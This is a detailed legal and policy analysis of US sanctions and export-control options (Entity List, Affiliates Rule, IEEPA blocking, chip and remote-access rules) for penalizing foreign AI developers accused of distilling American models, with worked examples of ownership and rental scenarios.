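A developer could easily evade a listing if it could buy through another company it owned. For years BIS applied each entry to a company's branches but not to its separately incorporated subsidiaries. A subsidiary could legally buy chips for its own business unless the committee listed it too, but it could not act as a front for its listed parent. BIS complained that companies kept creating new affiliates, which it then had to find and list.

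In September 2025, BIS replaced this approach with the Affiliates Rule. Under the rule, a listing would automatically extend to any foreign company in which one or more listed companies together owned at least 50 percent, directly or indirectly (Federal Register, 2025). BIS took the threshold from OFAC, which has long treated a company as blocked if blocked parties together own at least half of it. The House bill also uses 50 percent, but only to decide which affiliates the committee must consider.

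Suppose two listed Chinese developers own 30 percent and 25 percent of a cloud company in Singapore, and unrelated investors own the rest. The two listed developers together own 55 percent.

| Rule | Does it add the two stakes? | Result for the Singapore company |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List without the Affiliates Rule | No | Free to buy for itself, unless the committee lists it |
| BIS's Affiliates Rule | Yes | Automatically under Entity List restrictions |
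| OFAC's 50 percent rule | Yes, if both owners are under blocking sanctions | Automatically blocked |
| House bill | Unclear | At most, a committee vote on whether to list it |

The Affiliates Rule gives a part-owned company the strictest terms that apply to any of its listed owners. If the owner with 30 percent were subject to case-by-case review and the owner with 25 percent to a presumption of denial, suppliers to the Singapore company would face a presumption of denial. Footnotes would carry over in the same way, so a footnote 4 on the 25 percent owner's listing could extend the restrictions to foreign-made chips.

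The test also applies separately to each company in a chain of ownership, so a company falls under the restrictions if restricted companies own at least half of it. If the Singapore company owned half of an Indonesian one, the Indonesian company would be restricted too, even though the two listed developers' combined economic interest in it would be only 27.5 percent (half of 55).

Suppliers would have to work out who owned their customers, which is difficult when the owners are private. If a supplier knew that a company on the Entity List held a stake in a customer but could not establish its size, the supplier would have to resolve the question, find a license exception that applied or ask BIS for a license. A significant minority stake would not trigger the restrictions by itself, but BIS would expect the supplier to investigate. An affiliate could ask the committee to change its owner's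 entry to exempt it, which takes a unanimous vote.

The result under OFAC's rule would be different if only one of the Singapore company's owners were under blocking sanctions. The company would not be blocked, because that owner's 30 or 25 percent stake would be less than half.

The House bill is harder to apply because its April text counts an affiliate's ownership "in the aggregate." That could mean adding the stakes of two different offenders, as BIS and OFAC do. It could also mean adding one offender's direct and indirect stakes, in which case neither Chinese developer owns enough and the bill would not require a vote on the Singapore company.

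The Affiliates Rule was in force for only six weeks. It took effect on September 29, 2025, and BIS suspended it for a year from November 10, in a second notice in the Federal Register (2025). BIS estimated that the suspension would spare suppliers 245 license applications. That figure probably understates the rule's effect on trade, because a supplier who expects a refusal may drop the sale without applying.

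The Affiliates Rule was due to return on November 10, 2026, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) kept it suspended until January 10, 2027, without giving a reason. On the same day as BIS's extension, China extended the suspension of its own export controls on 16 American entities for two months. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry said this followed from trade talks with the United States. The matching dates suggest that the two countries now bargain over the Affiliates Rule.

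As of early December 2026, a listing does not automatically cover a company's subsidiaries. It will start to do so in January unless BIS extends the suspension again. If the suspension ends, the House bill's affiliate clause would add little for subsidiaries of a company that the committee had already listed. If it continues, each subsidiary will need its own entry, and the clause would at least make the committee consider adding one.

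## What do the president's emergency economic powers allow?

Unlike the Entity List, IEEPA lets a president freeze a foreign company's property and forbid Americans to do business with it. But Congress attached conditions to these powers and exempted trade in information. That exemption could matter a good deal for a company whose main product, an AI model, is a file of numbers.

### From a threat to a designation

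Section 202 of the U.S. Congress' *International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (1977) lets the president use emergency economic powers only against an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to US national security, foreign policy or the economy that comes wholly or largely from abroad. The president must first declare a national emergency over that threat, and must make a new declaration before using the powers against a new threat.

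Presidents usually declare the emergency in an executive order that also describes whose property the government may block. Under the order, the Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, names particular companies and people, a step called designation. In April 2015, for example, President Obama issued Executive Order 13694, which declared an emergency over malicious hacking, and OFAC has been adding names under it since.

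The president must consult Congress "in every possible instance" before using these powers, report to it immediately afterward, and report again every six months. Under a separate law, the National Emergencies Act, an emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it. Presidents routinely renew most emergencies. Congress can vote to end an emergency, but the president can veto the resolution.

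OFAC normally gives a company no warning before freezing its property, since a company with notice would move its money. It can also freeze property before reaching a conclusion, because Congress amended IEEPA in 2001 to let the government block property during an investigation. If a declared emergency covered model copying, the president could freeze a suspected distiller's assets while officials were still investigating who had opened the fake accounts.

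A designated company can ask OFAC to lift the designation, or it can challenge the designation in court. Judges tend to defer to the government on sanctions, and IEEPA allows officials to show a judge classified evidence that the company never sees.

### What a freeze does

Designation is the most common way OFAC uses its authority, according to OFAC's *Updating Provisions Related to Blocking and Other Actions Related to Specific Property*. OFAC usually puts a designated company on its Specially Designated Nationals List, which blocks the property of that company and of any company in which it owns at least half.

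A blocked company still owns its property but cannot use it. IEEPA allows the government to take ownership only when the United States is in armed hostilities or has been attacked.

"Property" includes debts and contracts as well as bank balances. Suppose OFAC blocked a Chinese AI developer that had $2 million in a California bank and was owed $50,000 by a customer in Texas. The bank would have to freeze the $2 million, and the customer could not pay the developer without OFAC's permission. An American cloud company would have to stop renting servers to the developer. Blocking would also make it illegal for Anthropic to sell the developer access to Claude, which an Entity List entry alone probably would not do.

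The ban on dealings applies to American citizens and permanent residents anywhere in the world, to companies organized under US law, and to anyone in the United States. An American engineer working for the developer in Beijing would need a license to keep the job. Most OFAC programs do not treat the foreign subsidiaries of American companies as US persons, but an American parent cannot help its subsidiary do anything the parent is barred from doing.

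OFAC can reach many foreigners because they do business in dollars. When a company in Singapore pays a Chinese supplier in dollars, the money usually passes through an American bank. If the supplier were blocked, that bank would have to freeze the payment, and the Singaporean company might itself have broken the law, because IEEPA also makes it unlawful to "cause" a violation. In 2017 the Singaporean engineering group CSE Global and a subsidiary agreed to pay OFAC about $12 million after the subsidiary sent dollar payments for work in Iran through American banks. A payment in yuan between two Chinese banks would avoid this problem.

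The House bill has no secondary sanctions, which penalize foreigners for dealing with a blocked company even when no American takes part. It also doesn't authorize blocking an offender's suppliers or financial backers merely for that support. Executive Order 13694, as printed in the Federal Register, does allow the Treasury to block anyone who has materially assisted the conduct it covers or provided goods or services to someone already blocked under it.

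### Licenses and penalties

OFAC can permit transactions that a freeze would otherwise prohibit. It issues a specific license in response to one applicant's request, while a general license lets anyone carry out a described type of transaction without applying. General licenses often give companies time to wind down their business with a newly blocked party.

On October 19, 2026, OFAC blocked a group of Chinese entities and at the same time issued two general licenses, one of them for winding down dealings with those entities, according to its *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026). The wind-down license runs until January 19, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Over Google Trade-Secret Theft* (2026), which gave the entities' American partners three months to disengage.

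A license to wind down dealings with a blocked party does not necessarily let that party collect what others owe it. RegAlert's *Publication of International Criminal Court-Related Sanctions Regulations Web General License 11* (2026) summarizes a license that allowed Americans to end their dealings with two International Criminal Court judges but required any payments to the judges to go into blocked, interest-bearing accounts in the United States.

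Just Security argues that sanctions on AI laboratories would need license policies and wind-down periods, because blocking would interrupt payments, hosting arrangements and licensing agreements. The House bill requires neither. IEEPA lets the president issue licenses, though, so OFAC could write them without further instruction from Congress.

Anyone who willfully violates a block faces a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. The government has ten years to bring a criminal or civil case. OFAC can impose civil penalties even on a company that did not know it was breaking the rules. The maximum civil penalty for each violation is twice the value of the transaction or $377,700, whichever is greater (Federal Register, 2025). Agencies normally raise such maximums each year for inflation, but last year's government shutdown prevented the collection of the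 price data they need. In *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, White House budget director Vought (2026) therefore told agencies to keep using the 2025 amounts.

OFAC rarely starts from the maximum. Its guidelines set a base penalty that depends on whether the case is egregious and whether the violator reported itself. For a single $1 million payment to a blocked developer, the base penalty would be:

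| | Violator reported itself | Violator did not report itself |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary case | $188,850 | $377,700 |
| Egregious case | $1 million | $2 million |

OFAC then adjusts the figure for the circumstances, such as the violator's compliance program and its cooperation.

### Powers that may already cover copying

The president does not need a new law to sanction at least some distillers. Executive Order 13694 allows sanctions on foreign companies that use trade secrets for commercial advantage, knowing they were misappropriated "through cyber-enabled means." The theft must also be reasonably likely to cause, or have materially contributed to, a significant threat to US security, foreign policy or the economy.

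Whether a model's answers contain trade secrets is debatable. The owner sells those answers to the public, and federal trade secret law treats reverse engineering as a lawful way to learn how a product works. But the law also counts misrepresentation as an improper means of acquiring a secret, and a laboratory that opens thousands of accounts under false names is misrepresenting itself. The government's case would be strongest if the distiller had extracted something the owner tries to hide, such as a model's full reasoning. It would be weak against a startup that used its own name and only broke the terms of service.

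A 2014 law, section 1708 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, fits distillation better. It lets the president block foreign persons who knowingly engage in or benefit from the "significant appropriation" of American technology or proprietary information through cyber espionage. The law defines espionage to include obtaining such information by "fraud, artifice, or deception" without the owner's permission. Proprietary information includes data derived from research investments and other commercially valuable information, even if it is not a trade secret, as long as the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it confidential and others cannot readily get it by proper means. Anthropic could argue that its bans on Chinese users and on training competing models are reasonable steps, but an accused laboratory would reply that what Anthropic sells to millions of customers is not confidential.

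The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which took effect in January 2023, covers less but has harsher consequences. Under the U.S. Code, the president must report to Congress on foreign persons responsible for significant theft of American trade secrets, and must impose at least five of twelve sanctions on each company in the latest report unless a waiver is in the national interest. The twelve include both of the House bill's penalties, blocking and the Entity List. The law expires in January 2030. The government first used it on February 24, 2026, against a Russian broker of hacking tools, which it also designated under Executive Order 13694 at the same time, according to Baker McKenzie's *US Sanctions Russian Zero Day Exploit Broker for Theft of Trade Secrets* (2026).

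Another IEEPA order, Executive Order 13873 of May 2019, lets the Commerce Department prohibit transactions in information technology supplied by companies subject to a foreign adversary's control. The department used it in 2024 to ban sales of the Russian company Kaspersky's antivirus software. But Commerce must find that the technology poses an undue or unacceptable risk to the United States or its people, and distilling Claude does not obviously make a Chinese model more dangerous to its American users. The order could keep such a model off the American market on security grounds, but it is poorly suited to punishing the developer for distillation.

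Compared with these powers, the House bill would make the government's case much easier to prove:

| Authority | What the government must show | Are imports of goods exempt? |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 13694 (2015) | Knowing use of stolen trade secrets, with a significant threat to the United States | Not by the order itself |
| Section 1708 (2014) | Knowing involvement in, or benefit from, significant theft of technology or proprietary information | Yes |
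| Protecting American Intellectual Property Act (2023) | Knowing involvement in, or benefit from, significant trade secret theft that threatens the United States | Yes |
| House bill | Unauthorized extraction to build or improve a model, including by breach of terms | No |

The bill drops the tests of secrecy and significance, and it covers account providers who never receive stolen information. It also lacks the usual exemption for imported goods, so a block under the bill could stop Americans from importing a developer's phones or robots as well as from paying for its software. The drafters may have left the exemption out by accident, because the House text defines "good," as bills with that exemption do.

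### Would the president need to declare an emergency?

The bill would let the president block an offender's property "pursuant to" IEEPA, but it does not specify whether the president must still declare an emergency first. Some other sanctions laws expressly waive that requirement.

On the stricter reading, IEEPA's conditions still apply. Section 202 says the powers "may only be exercised" to deal with a threat over which the president has declared an emergency, and the bill doesn't change that. The president would have to declare an emergency over model copying or treat it as part of an existing one. Under this reading, the bill would add an investigation, a list of names and some political pressure, but little new power to block.

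Alternatively, the bill could grant a separate power that uses IEEPA's mechanisms. Congress would then have already decided that copying is a threat and that blocking is an appropriate response, so a presidential declaration would serve no purpose. Courts also try to avoid interpretations that make a provision redundant. The penalties clause offers some support for this reading, because it applies IEEPA's penalties to violations of "this subsection." That would be unnecessary if every block under the bill were an order under IEEPA, which already punishes violations of such orders.

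The 2014 and 2023 laws use almost the same "pursuant to" wording, but both add that the president may use all the authorities in sections 203 and 205 of IEEPA to carry them out. Those sections contain the powers to block property and issue regulations. Neither law mentions section 202, which contains the emergency requirement, so there is a decent argument that Congress meant to grant the powers without requiring an emergency. That argument is weaker for the House bill, which has no such clause.

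OFAC's October 2026 entries cite the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act for each sanction and no executive order, which suggests that the Treasury considers that law sufficient by itself. But the Treasury could have fallen back on the 2015 emergency over hacking, so nobody had much reason to test whether the law was enough.

The stricter reading seems somewhat more likely to prevail, since the bill contains neither a waiver nor the clause in the two earlier laws. A president who wanted to avoid a lawsuit could declare an emergency in the order imposing the sanctions. Doing so would have little legal downside, but declaring a national emergency over Chinese AI companies during trade talks might be awkward. Congress could remove the doubt by adding one sentence to the bill.

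### The exemption for information

IEEPA does not let the president regulate or prohibit, "directly or indirectly," the import or export of information or informational materials. Representative Howard Berman sponsored the exemption in 1988 to protect trade in books, films and other works from sanctioned countries. The original text listed publications, photographs, microfilm and similar materials. Congress broadened it in 1994 to cover "any information," whether commercial or not and "regardless of format or medium of transmission." A related exemption protects personal communications that do not transfer anything of value.

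Judges relied on the exemption to block the first attempt to ban TikTok. In August 2020 President Trump used IEEPA to prohibit transactions with ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner. The Commerce Department then barred app stores from offering TikTok and, starting in November, barred companies from hosting it or carrying its traffic. Judge Carl Nichols in Washington stopped the app store ban on September 27, hours before it was due to start. On October 30 Judge Wendy Beetlestone in Philadelphia blocked the wider restrictions at the request of three people who made their living from TikTok videos, and Nichols did the same in December.

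The government argued that it was regulating business deals between companies, not the videos. Both judges thought the exemption probably applied, because the restrictions would stop Americans from exchanging videos with people abroad, and the law also forbids regulating such exchanges indirectly. These were preliminary rulings by trial courts. President Biden revoked the order in June 2021, before any appeals court had decided the question.

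It is less clear whether the exemption covers AI models. A model's weights are information in the ordinary sense, and an American who downloads them from a Chinese company's website is importing them. The law's list of examples is open-ended and includes CD-ROMs, which can hold software as well as music. Congress also broadened the exemption after finding the earlier version too narrow, so a court might hesitate to exclude a new format.

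However, every example in the list is something people read, watch or listen to, or a medium for storing it. People don't read the several hundred billion numbers in a model's weights but run them on a computer to do work, so a court could decide that weights are closer to a machine than to a book. A government lawyer could also argue that the TikTok ban was different because it would have stopped millions of users from exchanging their own videos.

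The exemption does not cover exports of information that falls under certain export controls. The president might therefore be able to stop an American company from sending controlled weights to a blocked developer, but could not use this exception to stop Americans from downloading the developer's own weights.

The answers a model produces are clearly information, but selling access to the model is a service. OFAC's rules for several countries, including Iran, limit the exemption to material "fully created and in existence" at the time of the transaction. Weights already on a public website would meet that test more easily than answers a model has not yet produced. A court doesn't have to accept OFAC's interpretation, and a customer could point out that the statute contains no such limit. Still, the case for exempting a free download of the weights looks considerably stronger than the case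 for a paid subscription to the model.

IEEPA may not cover freely available weights, because it applies only to property in which a foreigner has an interest. In November 2024 a federal appeals court in New Orleans ruled that OFAC could not block certain programs behind Tornado Cash, a service for hiding the source of cryptocurrency. The court reasoned that the programs were not property because nobody could own, control or alter them. Similarly, nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. But developers usually attach a copyright license to their weights, which suggests that they retain an interest, assuming copyright protects weights.

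Even a broad exemption would protect only the flow of information. OFAC could still freeze a developer's bank accounts, stop American investment in it and prevent American cloud companies from serving it. The House bill probably would not get around the exemption either. If section 5(b) borrows the powers in section 203 of IEEPA, it presumably borrows the limits in that section too. Congress could expressly override those limits, or it could ban a product by a separate law, as it did with TikTok in 2024. The Supreme Court upheld the TikTok law in January 2025.

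### The tariff ruling

In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. Trump had declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and then imposed duties on imports from most of the world. The Court held that the power to "regulate" importation does not include the power to tax it. The Constitution gives the taxing power to Congress, and IEEPA never mentions tariffs or duties.

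The ruling does little to help a company facing blocking sanctions. IEEPA expressly allows the president to "prevent or prohibit" dealings in foreign-owned property, and presidents have frozen assets under it since the Iran hostage crisis in 1979. The dissenters complained that the decision left the president able to ban a country's goods completely but unable to charge a small duty on them. A president would need another law to punish distillation with a special tariff on Chinese software or electronics.

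The case does show that the current Court will hold a president to IEEPA's wording in a matter of great political importance. That might encourage a challenge to a block on open-weight models, because the wording of the information exemption favors the challenger. The case is much less useful to a laboratory trying to unfreeze its bank account.

### Restrictions short of a freeze

OFAC can also prohibit only certain kinds of dealings with a company. In November 2020 Trump declared an emergency over American investment in companies that support China's military and barred Americans from buying their publicly traded shares. Biden replaced the list of companies in June 2021 and gave investors a year to sell their shares after a company was added. Americans can still buy a listed company's products, sell to it where export rules allow, and pay it in dollars.

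Companies have occasionally beaten such bans in court. The phone maker Xiaomi won an injunction in March 2021 after a judge found that the Defense Department had given weak reasons for calling it a military company, and the government soon dropped the designation.

A ban on trading public shares would do little to a privately held developer. It would matter more to MiniMax, which listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, although investors from other countries could still buy them. The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act includes a broader ban on Americans buying significant amounts of a company's shares or debt, whether or not they trade publicly. It also allows a cap of $10 million in any 12 months on loans from American banks to a company. OFAC imposed both restrictions in October 2026, but they added little because it was already blocking the entities involved.

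The president can use IEEPA to restrict investment without naming any company. Since January 2025, under an order Biden signed in August 2023, the Treasury has prohibited some American investments in Chinese AI developers, depending on how much computing power was used to train a model and what the model is for.

The House bill mentions only a complete block, but it doesn't prevent the president from using IEEPA directly to impose milder measures. Just Security favors starting with the Entity List, moving to intermediate measures under IEEPA if the copying continues, and keeping a complete block in reserve.

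## What would each penalty do to a company's supply of chips, bought or rented?

Export rules already keep Nvidia's best chips from every Chinese and Russian company, whether or not it has copied a model. Since November 2026 they have also restricted large-scale rental of those chips abroad. An Entity List entry would therefore take less away from a Chinese developer than it would have a few years ago. The developer would mainly lose access to ordinary servers and the chance to buy second-tier AI chips under license. Blocking would restrict the developer more, because American cloud companies could not rent it even one chip and it would have trouble paying foreign suppliers in dollars.

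### What is already off limits

BIS rates AI chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP), which is how many trillion operations a chip can do each second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Based on Nvidia's published speeds, its H200 chip scores about 15,800 and the newer Blackwell-generation B200 scores about 36,000.

Until January 2026, BIS presumed it would refuse a license to send an H200 or B200 to China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then moved the H200, its equivalents and weaker chips to case-by-case review. The change applies to chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, which includes the H200 but not the B200.

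The licenses come with strict terms:

- The exporter's total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it ships to customers in the United States.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test chips from every shipment.
- The chips may not go to military users or uses.
- The buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips over a network and keep out unauthorized parties.
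- The applicant must list remote users from China, Russia and six other places, including users whose parent company is based there.

The government also effectively taxes these sales. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) notes that the United States simultaneously raised tariffs on chips in the same performance range. Chips made in Taiwan must enter the United States for testing on their way to China, so they incur the duty.

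The January change covers only chips going to China and Macau. A Chinese company's subsidiary in another country still faces a presumption of denial, so Moonshot might find it easier to get H200s in Beijing than in Singapore.

BIS has required licenses for advanced chips going to such subsidiaries since November 17, 2023, but the requirement was in doubt for about a year. The Biden administration made it part of a worldwide licensing system, the AI Diffusion Rule, in January 2025, and in May the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the new system. On May 31, 2026, BIS confirmed in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the 2023 requirement still applied. Quartz (2026) reported that questions had arisen by then about whether Chinese AI companies had been getting high-end processors through their operations in countries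 such as Malaysia.

Companies also get some chips illegally. IAPS cites reports that DeepSeek trained its V4 model in China on Blackwell chips, which BIS has not opened to case-by-case licensing. Anyone who smuggled those chips was already breaking the law, and putting DeepSeek on another list would not make smuggling easier to detect.

The controls on Russia are much wider. Since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, BIS has required licenses for everything on the Commerce Control List and for many ordinary goods, including most computers and electronic parts. It normally denies those licenses. Foreign direct product rules extend the controls to many foreign-made goods. A Russian developer cannot legally buy an H200 or even an ordinary American server.

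### What an Entity List entry takes away

A Chinese developer on the Entity List would probably lose any chance of buying H200s. Its license applications would usually face a presumption of denial instead of the case-by-case review that other Chinese buyers get. Even if its entry allowed case-by-case review, the agencies that had just judged the company a threat would be considering its application. How much the company would lose depends on how many licenses BIS is granting to Chinese companies generally, and on whether Beijing lets them buy the chips.

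The developer would also have trouble renting H200s that another Chinese company had bought under license. BIS's January rule requires buyers to keep out certain remote users, including "prohibited part 744 parties." Part 744 of the export regulations contains the Entity List rules, so a Chinese cloud company that rented its licensed H200s to a listed developer would risk breaching the terms of its license.

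An AI data center also needs ordinary processors, networking equipment, storage and memory. An unlisted Chinese company can usually buy these from American suppliers without a license if they are not for military use. A listing that covered everything subject to the EAR would end that. Chinese companies make substitutes for much of this equipment, so the developer could still build data centers, but it might have to redesign them and accept slower or less reliable parts. If the committee added footnote 4 to the entry, the developer would lose many foreign-made parts as well.

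A listing would affect a Chinese developer less if it designs its own AI chips and has them made in Taiwan. Chip factories must already presume that an advanced chip is a restricted data center chip unless they can show otherwise. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS reduced the number of ways to overcome that presumption in November 2026, depending on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based.

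Listing a Russian developer would add almost no restrictions inside Russia. A listing would matter more to a subsidiary in a country such as Serbia, because such a subsidiary can generally buy ordinary American servers for its own use. But the committee would have to list the subsidiary too, unless the Affiliates Rule came back into force.

An Entity List entry would change chip supply most for a developer in a country such as France. No country-wide rule stops a French company from buying B200s, so an entry could immediately take it from nearly unrestricted supply to a presumption that export licenses will be denied. The House bill is chiefly about China and Russia, but a listing would cut chip supply more for a distiller based almost anywhere else.

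### What blocking adds to the loss of bought chips

Blocking would stop American companies from selling a developer even the goods that need no export license. For goods that do need one, an American supplier would need OFAC's permission as well as BIS's. Nvidia could not repair the developer's existing chips or provide paid software support.

Foreign suppliers would face fewer restrictions. A Taiwanese company could normally still sell storage equipment to the developer if the equipment contained no American technology, the payment did not involve dollars, and no American took part.

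Many foreign suppliers would probably stop selling to the developer anyway. A large electronics company probably has American banks, investors and component suppliers, and checking every sale for an American connection could cost more than the customer is worth. It might also worry that the president would extend the sanctions to the developer's suppliers. A small Chinese distributor with no business in the United States would have much less to lose.

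Blocking would also miss some sales that the Entity List covers. A reseller in Dubai could buy an ordinary American server and sell it to the blocked developer for yuan. BIS requires a license for such sales to companies blocked under certain sanctions programs, including those for terrorism and Russia, but it would have to add a new program for model copying to that group. If the developer were also on the Entity List, the reseller would need a license whatever currency it accepted.

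### Why companies could rent what they could not buy

Export controls were written for goods that move, but when a company in Shanghai rents a chip in Malaysia, the chip stays there and only data crosses the border.

In January 2009, BIS issued an advisory opinion that providing computing capacity in this way was not subject to the export regulations, and it reaffirmed that position in 2014. The law firm Wiley describes both decisions in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese developer could therefore rent chips that Nvidia could not legally sell to it. BIS took a similar view of software that a customer used on an American company's server, as long as the customer could not download it and received no code, license key or controlled technology.

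In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, introduced by Representative Mike Lawler, to give the Commerce Department power over such rentals. Huizenga, who introduced the distillation bill three months later, spoke in favor, arguing that "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either" (Congressional Record, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2026).

The act would add "remote access" to the activities that Commerce can regulate under the Export Control Reform Act, alongside exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country. The act would not itself ban any rental, but Commerce could then write rules requiring a license and penalize those who broke them. Commerce would have to keep two congressional committees informed about planned rules, but would not need their approval.

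The act covers network access by any foreign person to an item under US jurisdiction, if the secretary of commerce determines that using the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. Commerce could thus restrict a French distiller's access to rented chips as well as a Chinese one's. Representative Michael Baumgartner, a cosponsor, described the act more narrowly, telling the House that it covered people from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China.

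### What the November 2026 rule forbids

BIS acted ten months later without waiting for the new power. It filed *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) on November 16, and the rule took effect on publication three days later. In a press release, BIS (2026) said the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is an unusual origin for an export regulation.

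The rule requires a supplier to get a license to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips if it knows they are for a data center that will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to certain companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China or Russia. BIS will review applications case by case.

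"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, the equivalent of about 760 H200s or 330 B200s. That is far fewer chips than developers use to train a leading model, but enough for a good deal of smaller-scale training. An operator cannot avoid the threshold by dividing the chips among several buildings that run as one system. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS adds up the computing power of "linked data centers," which share resources, balance workloads and copy data among themselves.

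The rule also covers indirect access, so putting a middleman between the data center and the Chinese customer should not help. The New York Times has reported on one such arrangement, in which a company called Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data center in Johor, Malaysia, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Data centers and chip exporters must now investigate who owns and controls their customers.

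The rule also covers chips that data centers bought before it existed. If a data center starts providing significant computing power to a Chinese company, BIS treats the new use as a transfer that needs a license, even though the chips haven't moved. Data centers that were already doing so must obtain a license by February 17, 2027, 90 days after November 19, or "face future export restrictions," a serious threat to a company that needs a steady supply of new chips.

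There is an exception for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that online stores and social media companies show their users. BIS considers these systems less dangerous. The exception could be hard to police, because a company could use the same chips to recommend videos in the afternoon and train a language model overnight.

A separate part of the rule requires a license to send advanced chips to anyone in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier meets reporting requirements. A Malaysian-owned data center in Malaysia therefore needs a license for new chips even if it has no Chinese customers, while an American-owned one there needs a license only if it plans to provide significant computing power to a Chinese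 company or another restricted customer.

BIS also warned that it may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion, tighten those countries' access to chips, or put the people and companies involved on the Entity List. It could therefore use the list to punish a data center that secretly served a distiller, as well as the distiller itself.

The rule applies whether or not a Chinese company has copied anything, though its explanation includes "algorithmic theft" among the uses of computing power that BIS wants to prevent, along with weapons development and cyber-espionage. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), Moolenaar, the distillation bill's cosponsor, called the rule "an important step."

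It may already be affecting the market. The Business Times reports that Asian data centers are sounding out American clients to replace Chinese demand. According to an index the newspaper cites, the price of renting a B300, one of Nvidia's newer chips, fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 a few weeks later. Rental prices also fall for other reasons, and it is too early to tell how many licenses BIS will grant.

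### What a penalty still adds for rented chips

An Entity List entry has never clearly covered rented computing, because the customer does not receive the chip. This gap was the list's main weakness as a penalty for AI developers, and the November rule closes most of it for Chinese companies without adding any company to the list.

A listing would still affect BIS's licensing decisions. BIS might license a data center to serve an unlisted Chinese carmaker training a driving system, but it would be much less likely to approve the same service for a listed distiller.

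Listing would also affect data centers that did not need a license. The Business Times reports that Malaysia plans to alert its data centers to companies on US blacklists. An operator that depends on Nvidia might drop a listed customer to protect its own supply, even if the customer rented only 50 chips. This effect could be large, but it depends on how cautious operators are, and some would presumably accept the risk for a higher price.

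A listed developer could probably still legally rent amounts below the threshold. It could try to divide its training among data centers with different owners in different countries, though training one large model across distant sites is difficult. Smaller rentals would be useful for other work, such as running experiments or serving users.

Renting chips located in the United States is another possible gap. BIS's rule refers to data centers "wherever located," but the license requirement applies to exports, reexports and transfers within foreign countries. Nvidia's sale of a chip to a data center in Virginia is none of these. If the rule doesn't cover such chips, a Chinese developer could still rent them from an American company if that company's policies allowed it.

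The Remote Access Security Act could close both gaps, because it would give Commerce power over remote access itself, wherever the chips were and however few the customer used. It would also add remote access to what Commerce can restrict under the part of the Export Control Reform Act that covers supplies to listed companies. BIS could then make an Entity List entry cover rented chips explicitly.

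The act would also strengthen the legal basis for the November rule. BIS now has to argue that a data center "transfers" a chip when it takes on a Chinese customer, which is hard to reconcile with its 2009 opinion. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's assertions about earlier rentals contestable.

Of the two penalties, only blocking clearly covers rented chips today. An American cloud company could not serve a blocked developer from any location, regardless of the 12 million TPP threshold or the exception for recommender systems. This would also apply to a blocked French developer, which the November rule does not cover. A foreign cloud company could still rent chips to a blocked developer if it kept Americans and dollars out of the arrangement and complied with the export rules.

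### A Singapore subsidiary with chips in Malaysia

Suppose a Beijing developer owns 60 percent of a company in Singapore. The Singapore company rents 2,000 H200s from a Malaysian data center operator and pays in dollars. The chips total nearly 32 million TPP, more than twice the threshold. The table also shows what would happen if the company rented only 500, assuming the operator had no other Chinese customers.

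| Situation | Renting 2,000 H200s | Renting 500 H200s | Buying ordinary American servers for Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the November rule | Legal | Legal | Legal |
| After the November rule | Operator needs a BIS license | Legal | Legal |
| Parent on the Entity List, Affiliates Rule suspended | Operator needs a license, which BIS would probably refuse | Legal | Legal, if for the subsidiary's own use |
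| Subsidiary on the list too | Operator needs a license, which BIS would probably refuse | Probably legal | Seller needs a BIS license |
| Parent under blocking sanctions only | Operator needs a BIS license, and no American may take part | Legal only if no American takes part | American sellers may not supply it |

Before November 19, 2026, the operator could buy H200s from Nvidia without a license, because BIS did not require one for Malaysian companies. The Singapore company would have needed a license to buy the same chips, since its parent is Chinese, but not to rent them.

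After the rule, the subsidiary's Singapore address makes no difference, because its ultimate parent is headquartered in Beijing. If the rental began before publication, the operator has until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Otherwise, it needs one before the rental starts. The operator could instead cut the rental to 750 H200s, just under the threshold. It would still need a license to buy more H200s for any customer, because it is a Malaysian company in Malaysia.

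Suppose the End-User Review Committee put the Beijing parent on the Entity List in December 2026. Because BIS has suspended the Affiliates Rule, the listing would not automatically extend to the Singapore company, which could keep buying ordinary servers for itself, but not on behalf of its parent. If the suspension ended, or the committee listed the Singapore company separately, its suppliers would need licenses to sell it those servers. The smaller rental would probably remain legal either way, though the operator might decide to end it.

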